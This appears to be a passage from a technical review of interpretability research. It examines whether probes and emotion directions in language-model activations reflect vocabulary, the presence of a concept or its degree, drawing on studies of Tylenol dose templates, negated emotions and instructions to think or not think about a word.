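A probe for a concept may still have access to individual words even when it reads from a late layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation at each layer. Their accuracy fell at first, rose again in later layers, and fell once more near the end.

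Tests across languages give evidence against reliance on particular words, but much weaker evidence against reliance on the meanings of individual words. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from generated stories in five languages. When they left one language out and tested on it, the median AUC was 0.997 to 0.999 across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. A list of English words could not achieve this on stories in Mandarin. But a multilingual model may give a word and its translation similar activations, in which case a direction based on associated vocabulary would also work in the language left out.

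### What a matching baseline can refute

Suppose that every passage about envy in a dataset mentions money and that no other passage does. A model that infers envy from the events in a passage would separate the two groups perfectly, and so would a program that looks for words about money. Because both would get the same score, the dataset cannot distinguish between the vocabulary and presence accounts, and the program's success doesn't show that the model works the same way.

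Barenholtz acknowledges that his results do not establish that language models lack internal models of the world, and that decoding accuracy alone cannot settle the question. After his comparison, accurate decoding from stories without emotion words can no longer be cited by itself as evidence that a model represents emotions. It counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds what the vocabulary supports, and only if the excess has no other lexical explanation.

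One could reasonably object that the baseline is an unfair standard, because the vocabulary of envy is evidence of envy. A reader who notices that Mara prices the windows is also relying on words, and any good representation of envy should become more active when such words appear. Dataset designers therefore cannot entirely eliminate high baseline scores, and subtracting the baseline from a model's score does not measure understanding. A better test would use passages in which the vocabulary does not match the concept, such as an envious passage written in the vocabulary of home insurance.

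Barenholtz says his test cannot assess two kinds of evidence. The first comes from messages in which Sofroniew and colleagues varied a single number, because averaged word vectors are no use when the wording barely changes. The second comes from steering, because static vectors produce no text and have no later computation to alter. He expects these two sources to provide the best evidence about the models themselves.

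### Baselines for implied concepts

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to a static-vector result on the same items, and describe the size and kind of any advantage. Several baselines are useful for a dataset of implied concepts because they detect different things.

| Baseline | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|
| Search for the concept's name and synonyms | The ban on naming the concept failed |
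| Word-count classifier trained on the dataset's labels | Particular words, such as "urn" or "withdrawal", go with one label |
| Averaged static vectors with the same kind of probe | Families of related words go with one label, including words absent from the training passages |
| Static vector for the concept's name alone | The passages keep the company of the missing word |
| Average of the model's own starting vectors | The label is available from the model's input before any contextual computation |

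In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman found that words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon were slightly less common in the emotional vignettes (6.0%) than in their neutral controls (7.1%). VADER's more general word list still partly separated the two.

The last baseline in the table is the fairest comparison with later layers because it uses the same tokens and gives the probe the same number of inputs. Static vectors are at a disadvantage because they have only 300 numbers, while the activations have 4,096. All the trained baselines should use the same training and test passages as the main probe, and both members of a matched pair should be in the same set.

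As with the probes for ambition, researchers should also report how often the main probe is right on the passages that the best baseline gets wrong. If it gets most of them right, and human readers confirm the labels, that is much better evidence for the presence account than a few extra points of accuracy.

A further test uses words and concept labels together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual probe and predict activations from features of the text, including static vectors. They then leave out one feature at a time and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. For an implied concept, the comparison would be:

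contribution of the concept = U(words) − U(words and concept)

U is the share of variance in the activations that the prediction leaves unexplained on new passages. If adding a label for envy to the static vectors improves the prediction, the activations vary with envy in a way that the averaged vectors do not capture. Shen and colleagues applied the method to speech models and to BERT, where grammar and vocabulary each contributed separately. A single yes/no label can explain only a small part of the variance across thousands of activation values, so a test on envy should compare the improvement with that from shuffled labels. Using readers' ratings of how strong the envy is, instead of a yes/no label, would extend the test to the degree of envy.

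## Nearly identical wording in which the concept matters more or less

Word-based baselines estimate how much of a model's result the vocabulary could explain. A more direct approach is to keep the wording almost the same and vary how strongly the passage would evoke the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues did this by changing a single number. In one template, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

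### Changing only a number

As with the 12 everyday scenarios, Sofroniew and colleagues read the emotion scores at the colon before the reply. In a shorter summary, they report that the score for "afraid" keeps rising as the dose reaches life-threatening levels, while the score for "calm" falls.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiment in an open model and describes the original figure as showing six templates with four emotions each (afraid, calm, happy and sad). In another of the templates, "afraid" rises with the number of hours someone has gone without food. The cosine similarities all lie between about −0.08 and 0.08. Cosines this small don't by themselves indicate a weak effect, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

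The word account can't explain the rise, because the Tylenol sentence doesn't contain "afraid" at any dose. Fixed associations between words can't easily explain it either. Suppose that v is an "afraid" direction built from averaged static word vectors, that e₁₀₀₀ and e₈₀₀₀ are the vectors for the two numbers, and that the sentence has n words. The change in score is then:

s(8000) − s(1000) = v · (e₈₀₀₀ − e₁₀₀₀) / (n‖v‖)

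The formula uses only the length of the Tylenol sentence, 11 words, so any other 11-word sentence would show the same change, including one about someone who walked 8,000 steps instead of 1,000. Barenholtz therefore could not test the number templates with averaged vectors. If fear rises with the dose of a drug but not with the number of steps, the model must have combined the number with the words around it.

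Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions track what the prompt means and not just its words or numbers. Their evidence counts against the directions responding only to single words, but it is weaker against their responding to learned phrases. The training text probably contains overdose warnings that mention several thousand milligrams of Tylenol, and the model may associate that combination with emergency-related words. Testing unusual doses such as 7,340 mg would make it less likely that a learned phrase explains the result, though the model could still treat them as similar to doses that do appear in warnings.

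### The dose from layer to layer

Sofroniew and colleagues also traced the effect through the model with a more cheerful prompt, using two versions that differ by one digit. The user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug.

At that digit, the early layers show no clear systematic difference in emotion scores. The difference grows substantially in later layers, where "terrified" scores higher for 8,000 mg. The difference peaks sharply at the colon before the reply.

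Part of this pattern follows from the order of the text. At the "8", the model has not yet processed "000mg of Tylenol", so no layer can represent the full dose at that token. The tokens that follow are the same in both prompts and start with the same vectors, so they can differ only through attention to the digit. So a small difference in early layers would be expected at these tokens for any information about the dose, whether or not it concerned fear.

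The later difference is more informative because it lies along the "terrified" direction and has the expected sign. For the probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues, a rise over the layers could have meant merely that traces of words that hint at the concept had collected at the last token. That explanation works less well here because the digit "8" isn't frightening by itself. The model has to relate it to the unit and the drug before it can raise the score for terror.

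The "terrified" score rises on the user's own words even though the user is delighted, so it also can't simply measure the emotion that someone in the text expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues note this rise and interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. But the prompt is an awkward test of salience because it contains no fear that could be stronger or weaker.

The peak at the colon probably has more to do with the coming reply. With eight other prompts, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion scores at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply. For scores at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59. An overdose calls for a worried answer and a normal dose for a reassuring one, and this difference could produce the gap at the colon here and in the number templates.

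### A good marriage or a hard one

Another pair of prompts tests whether an emotional context persists through text that does not repeat it. In both, the user has been married for ten years, but in one the user writes that things have been "really hard" lately, and in the other "really good". The rest of the text is identical. The couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and the user asks what to do.

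In the early layers, "happy" differs most at the word that changes and hardly at all in the shared text about the party. In the late layers, a difference remains in that shared text. Sofroniew and colleagues call it substantial in their main text, but write in a caption that it peaks at "throwing" and then persists at low levels. These descriptions are compatible if the difference is large at the start of the party sentence and shrinks as the sentence continues. At the colon, "happy" is again substantially higher for the couple who are doing well.

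The late layers thus carry information about the marriage into sentences that are identical in both prompts. It is less clear whether this information goes beyond the words "good" and "hard" themselves. Unlike the digits in the dose prompts, these words have emotional associations, so averaged static vectors could be enough to distinguish the two prompts. The difference in the shared text could come from the model copying information about "good" forward.

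This comparison also replaces a happy background with an unhappy one instead of varying the amount of happiness in small steps. It would be better to vary a number. The user could write that the couple had argued on {X} of the past 30 days, and changing X would change the state of the marriage gradually without introducing a positive or negative word.

### Reproductions in open models

Hong rebuilt the 171 emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from a new set of 205,200 stories and read them at layer 21 of 32. The intended emotion scored highest in nine of 12 scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, whereas guessing would get one right on average. Its mean rank was 1.33, as it came second in two of the three failures and third in the other. An earlier attempt with 50 stories per emotion got six of 12 right, with a mean rank of 3.17.

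Hong scored four emotions in each of six number templates, which gives 24 trends. Hong measured each trend with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the numbers with the order of the scores. It equals 1 if every higher number gets a higher score, and −1 if every higher number gets a lower one.

| Test in Llama 3.1 8B | Result | Hong's threshold for success |
|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion ranked first | 9 of 12 | 8 |
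| Trend in the expected direction | 19 of 24 | 17 |
| Correlation beyond 0.7 in either direction | 20 of 24 | 12 |

Guessing would get about 12 of the 24 directions right, so 19 is a fairly good result. But the trends are not independent, because a template that raises "afraid" will often lower "calm". The last row also counts strong trends in the wrong direction as successes. Five trends went the wrong way and only four were weak, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way.

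Even a perfect score would not show that the activations track degree. A detector that gives 0 for the three lowest of six doses and 1 for the three highest only separates safe doses from dangerous ones, yet its Spearman correlation with the dose is 0.88, well above the threshold. Showing that the activations track degree would require consistent differences among the dangerous doses, or among the safe ones.

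The effect sizes in Llama and Claude are not comparable. Hong plots values between −1.5 and 2.0 and calls them cosine similarities, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Hong attributes the wide range to the length of Llama's activations, but a cosine would divide out that length. The values are probably projections that were not divided by activation length. The order of the scores within a template may still be right, since activations for such similar prompts should have similar lengths.

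Hong also chose Llama 3.1 8B after a smaller trial of several open models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 4B. It did best, passing seven of 11 checks compared with six for Qwen3-8B, so its results may be better than those of a typical open model of its size. In the full reproduction, it failed one check outright. When Hong steered with 35 emotions, only three shifted the model's preferences in the expected direction.

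*Gemotions* (2026) and Hollowell found much of the same arrangement of emotion directions in larger Gemma models, Gemma 4 31B and the base version of Gemma-2-27B respectively. Neither tested the number templates or the 12 scenarios, so their results don't show whether the directions respond to a dose. Hollowell deliberately left out tests concerning an assistant's behaviour.

These studies bear on whether emotional information should also appear late in other models. They mostly examine valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion is, and arousal, which is how agitated or calm it is. In Hollowell's reproduction, the main axis of the emotion directions correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.48 in the starting word vectors and 0.72 about two-thirds of the way through the model. The correlation for arousal rose from 0.18 to 0.67 over the same stretch, so the computation in between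 contributes far more to arousal than to valence.

Arousal ranks kinds of emotion, though the term suggests the strength of an emotion. It places outrage above nostalgia but doesn't distinguish strong nostalgia from faint nostalgia.

The pattern across layers also varies by model. *Gemotions* reports that an axis from positive to negative emotions dominates at all 11 layers examined, from 8% to 92% of the model's depth. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that valence was strong in the early layers of the smaller Gemma-4-E4B-it but collapsed towards the end. A dose effect that is strongest in Claude's late layers could therefore be weak or absent at the same relative depth in another model, and a reproduction that measures only one layer might miss it.

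### Incidental and decision-relevant mention

Demographic information is another test case, alongside emotion. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations distinguish incidental mentions of demographic information from mentions that could sway a decision. Its 903 prompts, written by language models, are requests for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Every prompt includes demographic information, either as an administrative detail or as something subtly relevant to the decision.

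One hiring prompt might list an applicant's age next to her telephone number, while another might mention her age in a question about how long she would stay in the job. Her age matters more in the second prompt, but both mention it, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt mentions demographic information would score 0.5.

The linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.82, and classifiers based on embeddings from sentence models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, reached 0.71 to 0.72. The probes misranked about 7 in every 100 pairs of an incidental and a relevant mention, compared with 18 for the word counts. The result held in both Llama and Qwen models, though the best layers differed between them.

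One generator wrote the training prompts, and a different one wrote all the prompts used for scoring. This partly avoids the single-generator problem in the data of Abdelwahab and colleagues. The two generators may still write in similar ways, especially if they follow similar instructions. For example, both may use words like "concern" or "fit" when they make age relevant.

Word counts alone score 0.82, so the wording differs a good deal between the two kinds of prompt. This is a looser control than in the dose templates, where only a number changes. The embeddings did worse than word counts, so beating the embeddings adds little. A harder comparison would use averaged static vectors, as in the pain study.

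With these reservations, the probes are the more direct evidence that activations can reflect how much a concept matters when every text mentions it. However, the evidence covers only two classes of framing, so, as with other yes/no labels, it doesn't show whether activations track degrees of importance. The paper leaves open how well its controlled distinction matches people's judgements of implicit bias.

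### Danger, fear and the weight of a concept

The dose templates have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Their wording is almost identical and the dose varies by degree, but a larger dose most directly increases the danger to the user, which is different from how much the text emphasizes fear. Sofroniew and colleagues built the "afraid" direction from stories about frightened people, where danger and the salience of fear usually occur together, so the direction could respond to either.

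Varying danger and fear separately would show which matters more:

| Prompt | Danger | Fear in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, and the user feels great | low | none |
| 8,000 mg, and the user feels great | high | none |
| 1,000 mg, and the user is shaking with fear | low | strong |
| 8,000 mg, and the user is shaking with fear | high | strong |

A score that tracks danger would be high in the second and fourth rows, and a score that tracks fear in the text would be high in the last two. The comparison of 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg covers only the first two rows. It shows that danger can raise the score for "terrified" even when nobody in the text is afraid.

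Whether that counts as salience depends on how salience is defined. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the activations as following an emotion's relevance to the present context and to the text that comes next. Fear is more relevant to an overdose than to a normal dose in this sense, because a sensible reply will express alarm. If salience means how strongly the passage itself develops fear, then fear is not salient in the cheerful overdose passage.

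Another possible explanation is that the score reflects confidence that the situation is dangerous and doesn't distinguish moderate danger from extreme danger. A user who has taken 3,000 mg might or might not be in trouble, while one who has taken 8,000 mg clearly is, so the score would rise between the two.

These explanations are harder to separate because there are only six templates. The curves for all four emotions come from the same six situations, and the layer-by-layer analysis uses one prompt with two doses. A peculiarity in how Claude handles medical emergencies could explain much of the pattern in the Tylenol prompts.

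A template for envy could avoid several of these problems by naming the emotion and varying only its degree, as in "Mara envied her sister's new house and lay awake over it for {X} minutes." Mara is envious whether X is 2 or 200, and the sentence mentions envy once either way. As X grows, a score that tracks degree should rise, while one that tracks mention or presence should stay flat. The test would also need a control sentence that uses the same numbers for something unrelated to envy, such as "Mara envied her sister's new house and lived {X} minutes away from it." If the score rose only in the first sentence, the size of the number could not explain the rise.

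## Concepts that are named but denied, set aside or attributed to someone else

The envy template uses the word once and varies how much envy there is. A text can also name a concept that is absent from the situation it describes. For example, "Mara felt no envy of her sister's new house" should score high on a detector for the word but lower on a measure of the concept. Researchers have tested denials like this one, emotions that belong to someone else, and concepts that a prompt tells the model not to think about.

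### Feeling and not feeling an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user reports feeling an emotion with messages in which the user reports not feeling it. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the emotion's score at the emotion word was similarly positive in both versions. By the late layers, it had dropped to almost zero when the user denied the emotion but remained strongly positive when the user affirmed it.

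The early layers therefore behave much like a word detector at that token, and the late layers do not. The word "not" could not produce this drop for every emotion simply by adding its own fixed associations. In a score built from averaged static vectors, "not" contributes a fixed amount along each emotion direction, whatever it negates. If those directions were built like the ones of Sofroniew and colleagues, they would add up to zero, and so would these contributions:

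v₁ · e + … + v₁₇₁ · e = (v₁ + … + v₁₇₁) · e = 0

If e, the vector for "not", lowers the score for "sad", it must raise the score for at least one other emotion. Learned phrases are harder to rule out, because "not happy" is a common way of saying "sad" and the model may have learned associations for the whole phrase.

The pattern is different at other tokens. At "now", which ends the user's statement, the early layers already distinguish the two versions. This may be because "now" has no emotional content of its own to mask information from earlier words. At the colon before the reply, the emotion and the effect of the negation appear only in later layers, which fits the earlier evidence that scores there reflect the upcoming reply.

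The late-layer drop fits the idea that the directions measure how strongly an emotion is felt better than the idea that they measure how much the text is about it. But a score near zero does not mean that the activation is the same as if the user had never mentioned the emotion. Each direction compares one emotion with the average of all 171, and denying one emotion often implies another. For example, someone who is "not calm" is probably nervous, and that alone could lower the "calm" score. A third version of the message that mentions no emotion would be a better baseline.

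### Emotions that belong to different people

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement refers to both people again. At the emotion words, the matching scores were high from the early layers onwards. This fits the presence account as well as the word account, because attributing an emotion to one of two people, unlike denying it, does not remove it from the scene.

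The later references are more informative because both emotion words come before them. A detector that registers any earlier emotion word would therefore give the two emotions similar scores. But when "her" referred back to a calm friend, for example, the "calm" score was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the score for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model must have connected each person with the right emotion.

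The model could do this by finding the earlier mention of the person and copying information from the emotion word next to it. That would let it keep track of who is calm without estimating how calm she is. The scenarios also name both emotions, so they don't show whether a reference would revive an emotion that the model had to infer. A scenario could test this by describing Mara pricing her sister's windows and hoping for a leak, and her brother helping with the move, then referring to each of them again.

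Another experiment suggests that a low score may not mean a concept is absent. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. They used these to build one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two directions for the same emotion were nearly at right angles, and the original story directions were closer to those for the current speaker. If an assistant replies calmly to a furious user, the usual "angry" score could be low during the reply even though the activations still represent the user's anger along another direction.

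These directions depend on which party is speaking, not on whether that party is a human or an assistant. Replacing the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions. The directions for the other party's emotion also seem to include how the current speaker might react.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

A prompt can also name a concept unrelated to the text the model is about to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt told them not to think about the word. Both prompts contain "aquariums" but the sentence does not, so the sentence's wording cannot explain a difference in scores on it.

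Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the written sentence and a direction for the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity for "aquariums" was high on some tokens when the model was told to think about it, and lower but still slightly above zero when told not to. On average, every Claude model tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most still represented it above baseline when told not to. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the model.

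In Opus 4.1, promising a reward ("If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded") raised the similarity about as much as a direct instruction did ("Think about aquariums").

The control prompts are the most useful part of the experiment for telling mention from relevance. They contain the word in a positive or negative statement but don't tell the model to do anything about it. In one pair, the statement is that the thing the word names does or doesn't exist. In another, it is that the user does or doesn't often think about it. The gap in score between the positive and negative versions of these prompts was much smaller or absent. It was also small when the model would be rewarded or punished if the user, rather than the model, thought about the word. The score therefore depends on who is supposed to think about the word, and not only on whether the phrase around it is positive or negative.

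Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, may always copy a little of most earlier words. An instruction to think about aquariums could then mark certain tokens as worth more attention, so the heads copy more of the word. Lindsey calls the marked tokens "salient", meaning that they attract attention within the model, not that a reader would find the concept important to the passage.

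The direction may also partly represent preparing to say "aquariums", because Lindsey took it from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about the word. In the older Claude 3 models, the similarity was still above baseline at the final layer, where it could influence the next word, but in Opus 4.1 it had returned to baseline by that layer.

### The same experiment in open models

A replication in Gemma 3 27B Instruct found the same effect, but much weaker. The increase after "think" was well within the range of similarities for unrelated words, and was clear only when the same sentence was compared with and without the instruction. Unlike Lindsey's comparison, the replication included a prompt that never mentions the word. Scores after "don't think" were barely above those for this prompt, by at most a tenth of the difference that "think" produced.

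The weak effect may reflect a poor measure. An automatic method that describes activations in ordinary language separated the conditions almost completely. Its descriptions were scored from 0 to 100 for how clearly they referred to the word, and the scores averaged 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention. The direction built with Lindsey's method was also poor at distinguishing unrelated texts from texts that were about a concept but didn't name it, so the main results of the replication used a different direction, built from activations at the word itself.

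The increase was largest on words such as "the" and "of", which the concept could plausibly follow. The model also failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 responses after "think", compared with four of 2,500 after "don't think". Most of the failures after "think" occurred because the model worked the concept into the sentence. The analysis excluded these responses, but they support the idea that the score partly reflects a tendency to write the word.

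A larger replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word above baseline after "think". After "don't think", the scores were close to baseline but often slightly positive. Neither Qwen3 nor Gemma 3 showed a clear trend with size, which makes a simple attention mechanism more plausible than one that only highly capable models have.

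### Intensity from 1 to 4

An instruction can also specify how much a concept should matter to the model's task. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in 25 open models from seven families, with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They combined 50 neutral sentences with ten concepts, such as bread and denim, and told the models to think about the concept "at intensity 1 out of 4", or at 2, 3 or 4.

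They measured the effect of the plain "think" and "do not think" instructions with d′, which divides the change in the average score by the usual variation between sentences:

d′ = (mean score with instruction − mean score without) / standard deviation without

They computed Spearman's correlation between the instructed level and the score across the four intensities. The table gives results for nine of the models. The third column is positive if the score is lower than it is without any mention of the concept.

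| Model | Rise after "think" (d′) | Fall below baseline after "do not think" (d′) | Order of the four intensities (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.55 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.52 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 |
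| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 13.30 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The correlation was above 0.9 in 11 of the 25 models. A model that only switched between a low state for levels 1 and 2 and a high state for levels 3 and 4, with random variation within each pair, would have an average correlation of 0.8. It would put both pairs in the right order a quarter of the time (a correlation of 1), one pair half the time (0.8) and neither pair a quarter of the time (0.6). Scores above 0.9 are therefore good evidence that a model does more than switch between two states.

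They are weaker evidence that the scale is even, because a model whose score rises a lot between levels 2 and 3, and slightly but consistently between the other levels, would still get a perfect 1.

Mistral Small 3.1 responded to "think" more strongly than almost any other model but often put the four levels of intensity in the wrong order. This suggests that representing a concept strongly on request and grading its strength are separate abilities. "Think intensely about" scored higher than "think about" in some models but lower in Mistral Small 3.1, so numbers were the more reliable way to set the intensity.

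Kowalski and colleagues accepted copies that were at least 85% similar to the original sentence, so this filter alone does not exclude responses that contain the concept's name. For example, if the original sentence was "The old photograph brought back forgotten memories" and a model added "of bread", the copy would still be about 92% similar. Higher intensities may make such additions more likely.

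These results are more relevant to the degree account than those from most yes/no probes, because every prompt names the concept and only the stated strength changes. But the prompt says outright how strongly the model should think about the concept while copying, whereas a reader of the sentence about Mara's late compliment must infer from her behaviour how envious she is. A model could follow the numbers perfectly and still be poor at making that inference.

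### When cosine and projection disagree

Lindsey used cosine similarity, while Kowalski and colleagues used projection, which is the cosine multiplied by the activation's length. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.020 with the "bread" direction when the prompt doesn't mention bread. Its projection is 2. If the instruction "do not think about bread" raises the cosine to 0.025 but shortens the activation to 80, the projection is still 2. The activation therefore seems to retain some representation of bread when measured by cosine but none when measured by projection.

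Kowalski and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 27B. In its later layers, the cosine stayed above baseline after "do not think", but the activations became shorter, which brought the projection closer to baseline. They prefer projection, which measures the amount of the concept in an activation, because it captures changes in both cosine and length. Cosine, which measures the concept's share of the activation, also has an advantage. Most current models rescale activations before each layer uses them, which removes much of the effect of length.

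Length could also affect the intensity results. If "4 out of 4" simply made activations longer, any direction with a positive cosine would score higher, even one unrelated to bread. Comparing the scores with those for unrelated concepts would detect this. Kowalski and colleagues made such a comparison in a separate experiment, where Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials while thinking about one of 30 concepts. After they subtracted the average change for the other 29 concepts, the instructed concept still scored above baseline, though not clearly on the hardest problems. The effect of the plain "think" instruction in that model is therefore specific to the concept. The researchers did not report the same correction for the four intensities.

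A few unusually large entries in the activations can also distort the cosine. In the replication with 14 models, the Gemma 3 results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted the average activation.

### Whether the remainder reflects the word or the instruction

Taken together, the prompts vary the word and its relevance to the task partly independently:

| Prompt | Word present | Relevance to the task | Result on the written sentence |
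|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | no | none | baseline |
| The user often, or doesn't often, think about the word | yes | none | little or no gap between the two versions |
| Do not think about the word | yes | something to avoid | near baseline, often slightly above |
| Think about the word | yes | something to do | above baseline |
| Think about it at intensity 1 to 4 | yes | something to do, to a stated degree | rises with the level in many models |

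Most of the increase after "think" must come from the instruction, because "do not think" names the same concept and has a much smaller effect. Kowalski and colleagues add that the score rises in the part of the sentence where the model is supposed to think about the concept, most reliably at the end. Naming the concept in the prompt would not by itself explain that timing.

The small remainder after "do not think" is harder to attribute. It could reflect only the mention, if attention heads carry forward some information about any earlier word. It could also come from the instruction, since a model has to recognise a concept to avoid it. The four failures after "don't think" in the Gemma 3 27B replication illustrate the second possibility, and all occurred when the sentence itself contained the forbidden word. Told not to think about bread, the model changed "Fresh bread was baking in the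 oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment". It could hardly have removed both the bread and the oven without representing what the sentence was about.

How often a trace of the concept remains depends on the method. In six of the 25 models that Kowalski and colleagues tested, the average score stayed at least slightly above baseline at every layer. In the other 19, it reached or fell below baseline in at least one layer, but Kowalski and colleagues report the layer where the score fell most, so a trace could remain in other layers. By contrast, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* reports that concepts a model is forbidden to write about remain highly recoverable from its activations. These findings are compatible, because a trained probe can detect a small but consistent difference that hardly changes the average score along one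 direction.

Researchers could separate the two sources of the remainder by comparing "Do not think about bread" with a prompt that mentions bread only in passing, measuring both against a prompt that doesn't mention it. If the scores were equally high, the word alone would explain the remainder. If the prohibition scored higher, the difference would come from the need to avoid the concept. Lindsey's control prompts already contain the passing mentions, but comparing their positive and negative versions doesn't answer this question, which requires measuring how far each score is above the no-mention baseline.

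## How the signal rises and falls across a longer text

Most of the texts so far have been a few sentences long. In a longer text, a theme can come up, disappear for pages and return. Mara might price her sister's windows in one chapter, spend the next at work and go back to the house in a third. Her envy could leave a trace in the activations throughout the work chapter, or only where the text expresses it. If the trace persists, a probe on a single token could reveal a theme of the whole text rather than only what the current passage is about.

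### Stories with the concept in two sentences

Abdelwahab and colleagues tested this with 50 stories for each of their four concepts. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two transition sentences, the 11th and 22nd of 32. The concept appears only in these transitions. A language model first wrote three paragraphs unrelated to the concept, then added the transitions, which had to make the concept obvious without naming it. The researchers ran their classifier on each sentence separately and kept only the stories in which it found the concept in the transitions and nowhere else.

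They then applied the probes from their short passages after every word of each story. One probe read the activation at the word's last token. Another read the cumulative average, the mean of all activations from the start of the story up to that word.

In layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the last-token score for ambition, averaged over the 50 stories, rose above 0.5 in the transition sentences and fell back below it afterwards. The cumulative average did not show this pattern. The other concepts and models showed similar trends. In one text, part of a sentence implied investigation and another part implied ambition, and each probe responded to the part that implied its concept.

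The score falls after each transition. A character who longs to win a championship in the 11th sentence presumably still longs for it in the 15th, but the score has dropped by then. The score therefore tracks what the text is expressing at that point, not everything that remains true of the character. The model may still represent the ambition along another direction that this probe doesn't measure.

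The choice of layer may make the pattern look cleaner than it is. For each concept and model, the researchers picked the layer that best showed the rise and fall, using the same 50 stories on which they measured it. In Llama-3-8B, this was layer 7 for democracy, 10 for envy, 13 for ambition and 31 for investigation. Across the seven models, the best layers ranged from a fifth of the way through the model to almost the end. Because they vary so much, some may have been chosen because of chance features of these stories. Choosing the layer on 25 stories and testing it on the other 25 would show how much this matters.

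### A fairer rival for the probe

Averaged starting vectors were 87% accurate on short passages, which left a bag-of-words account possible. Abdelwahab and colleagues take the failure of the cumulative average in the stories as evidence against that account.

However, a cumulative average would hide the concept even if every sentence gave a perfect signal. Suppose that a probe's raw score is 3 for a sentence with ambition and −3 for any other, and that all sentences are equally long. At the end of the first transition, the cumulative score is:

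(10 × (−3) + 3) / 11 = −2.45

Converted to a value between 0 and 1, this is 0.08, up from 0.05 one sentence earlier. The score returns to exactly the same level at the second transition, so it never comes near 0.5.

The averages in the published comparison also come from layer 13, where activations already reflect context. If averaging hides the concept even there, its failure can't show that the model does more than count words.

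A fairer rival would forget old words. One could average the model's starting vectors over the last 15 words only:

sₜ = w · (eₜ₋₁₄ + … + eₜ) / 15 + b

Here eₜ is the starting vector of the current word (treating each word as one token), and w and b come from the layer-0 probe for the short passages. This word-based score would still rise as a transition sentence filled the window, if the sentence used typical words for ambition, and it would fall within 15 words of the sentence's end. If it rose and fell as clearly as the last-token score, the stories would provide no evidence that the signal reflects more than vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues do not report this comparison.

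The stories don't test whether a model combines clues from different places, because the classifier recognised the concept in each transition sentence on its own. Even a poor result for the moving window would leave that question open. For example, "She set the alarm for five again" implies ambition only if the reader remembers that she is training for a race. A window that covers just this sentence would miss the ambition, while an activation could reflect the earlier text.

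### Emotions in the current phrase

Sofroniew and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They describe the emotion directions as tracking the locally operative emotion, meaning the one relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. Even in the stories used to derive the directions, the scores were generally highest where the text expressed an emotion or gave reason to infer it.

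The same pattern appears in conversations. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one that suits the reply, as when a user brushes off weeks of chest pain. Across the eight, emotion scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon before the reply. In a separate transcript, the user asks about a contract but has forgotten to attach it. The "surprised" score is low on the request and jumps when the model writes, in its reasoning before the answer, that there is no file. The researchers chose this example from the highest-scoring of more than 6,000 transcripts, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

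Some context carries over, as the late layers showed in the anniversary prompts, but a low score in the middle of a text is poor evidence that an emotion is unimportant to the text as a whole. A story about a grieving widow may spend a page on her arranging the caterers, and the "sad" score could be low for most of that page. If these directions track degree, they track how much an emotion matters at that point in the text.

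### The search for a persistent emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that would reveal a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant there. They generated dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion, and varied how the character then spoke. They trained a logistic probe to classify the character's emotion as one of 15.

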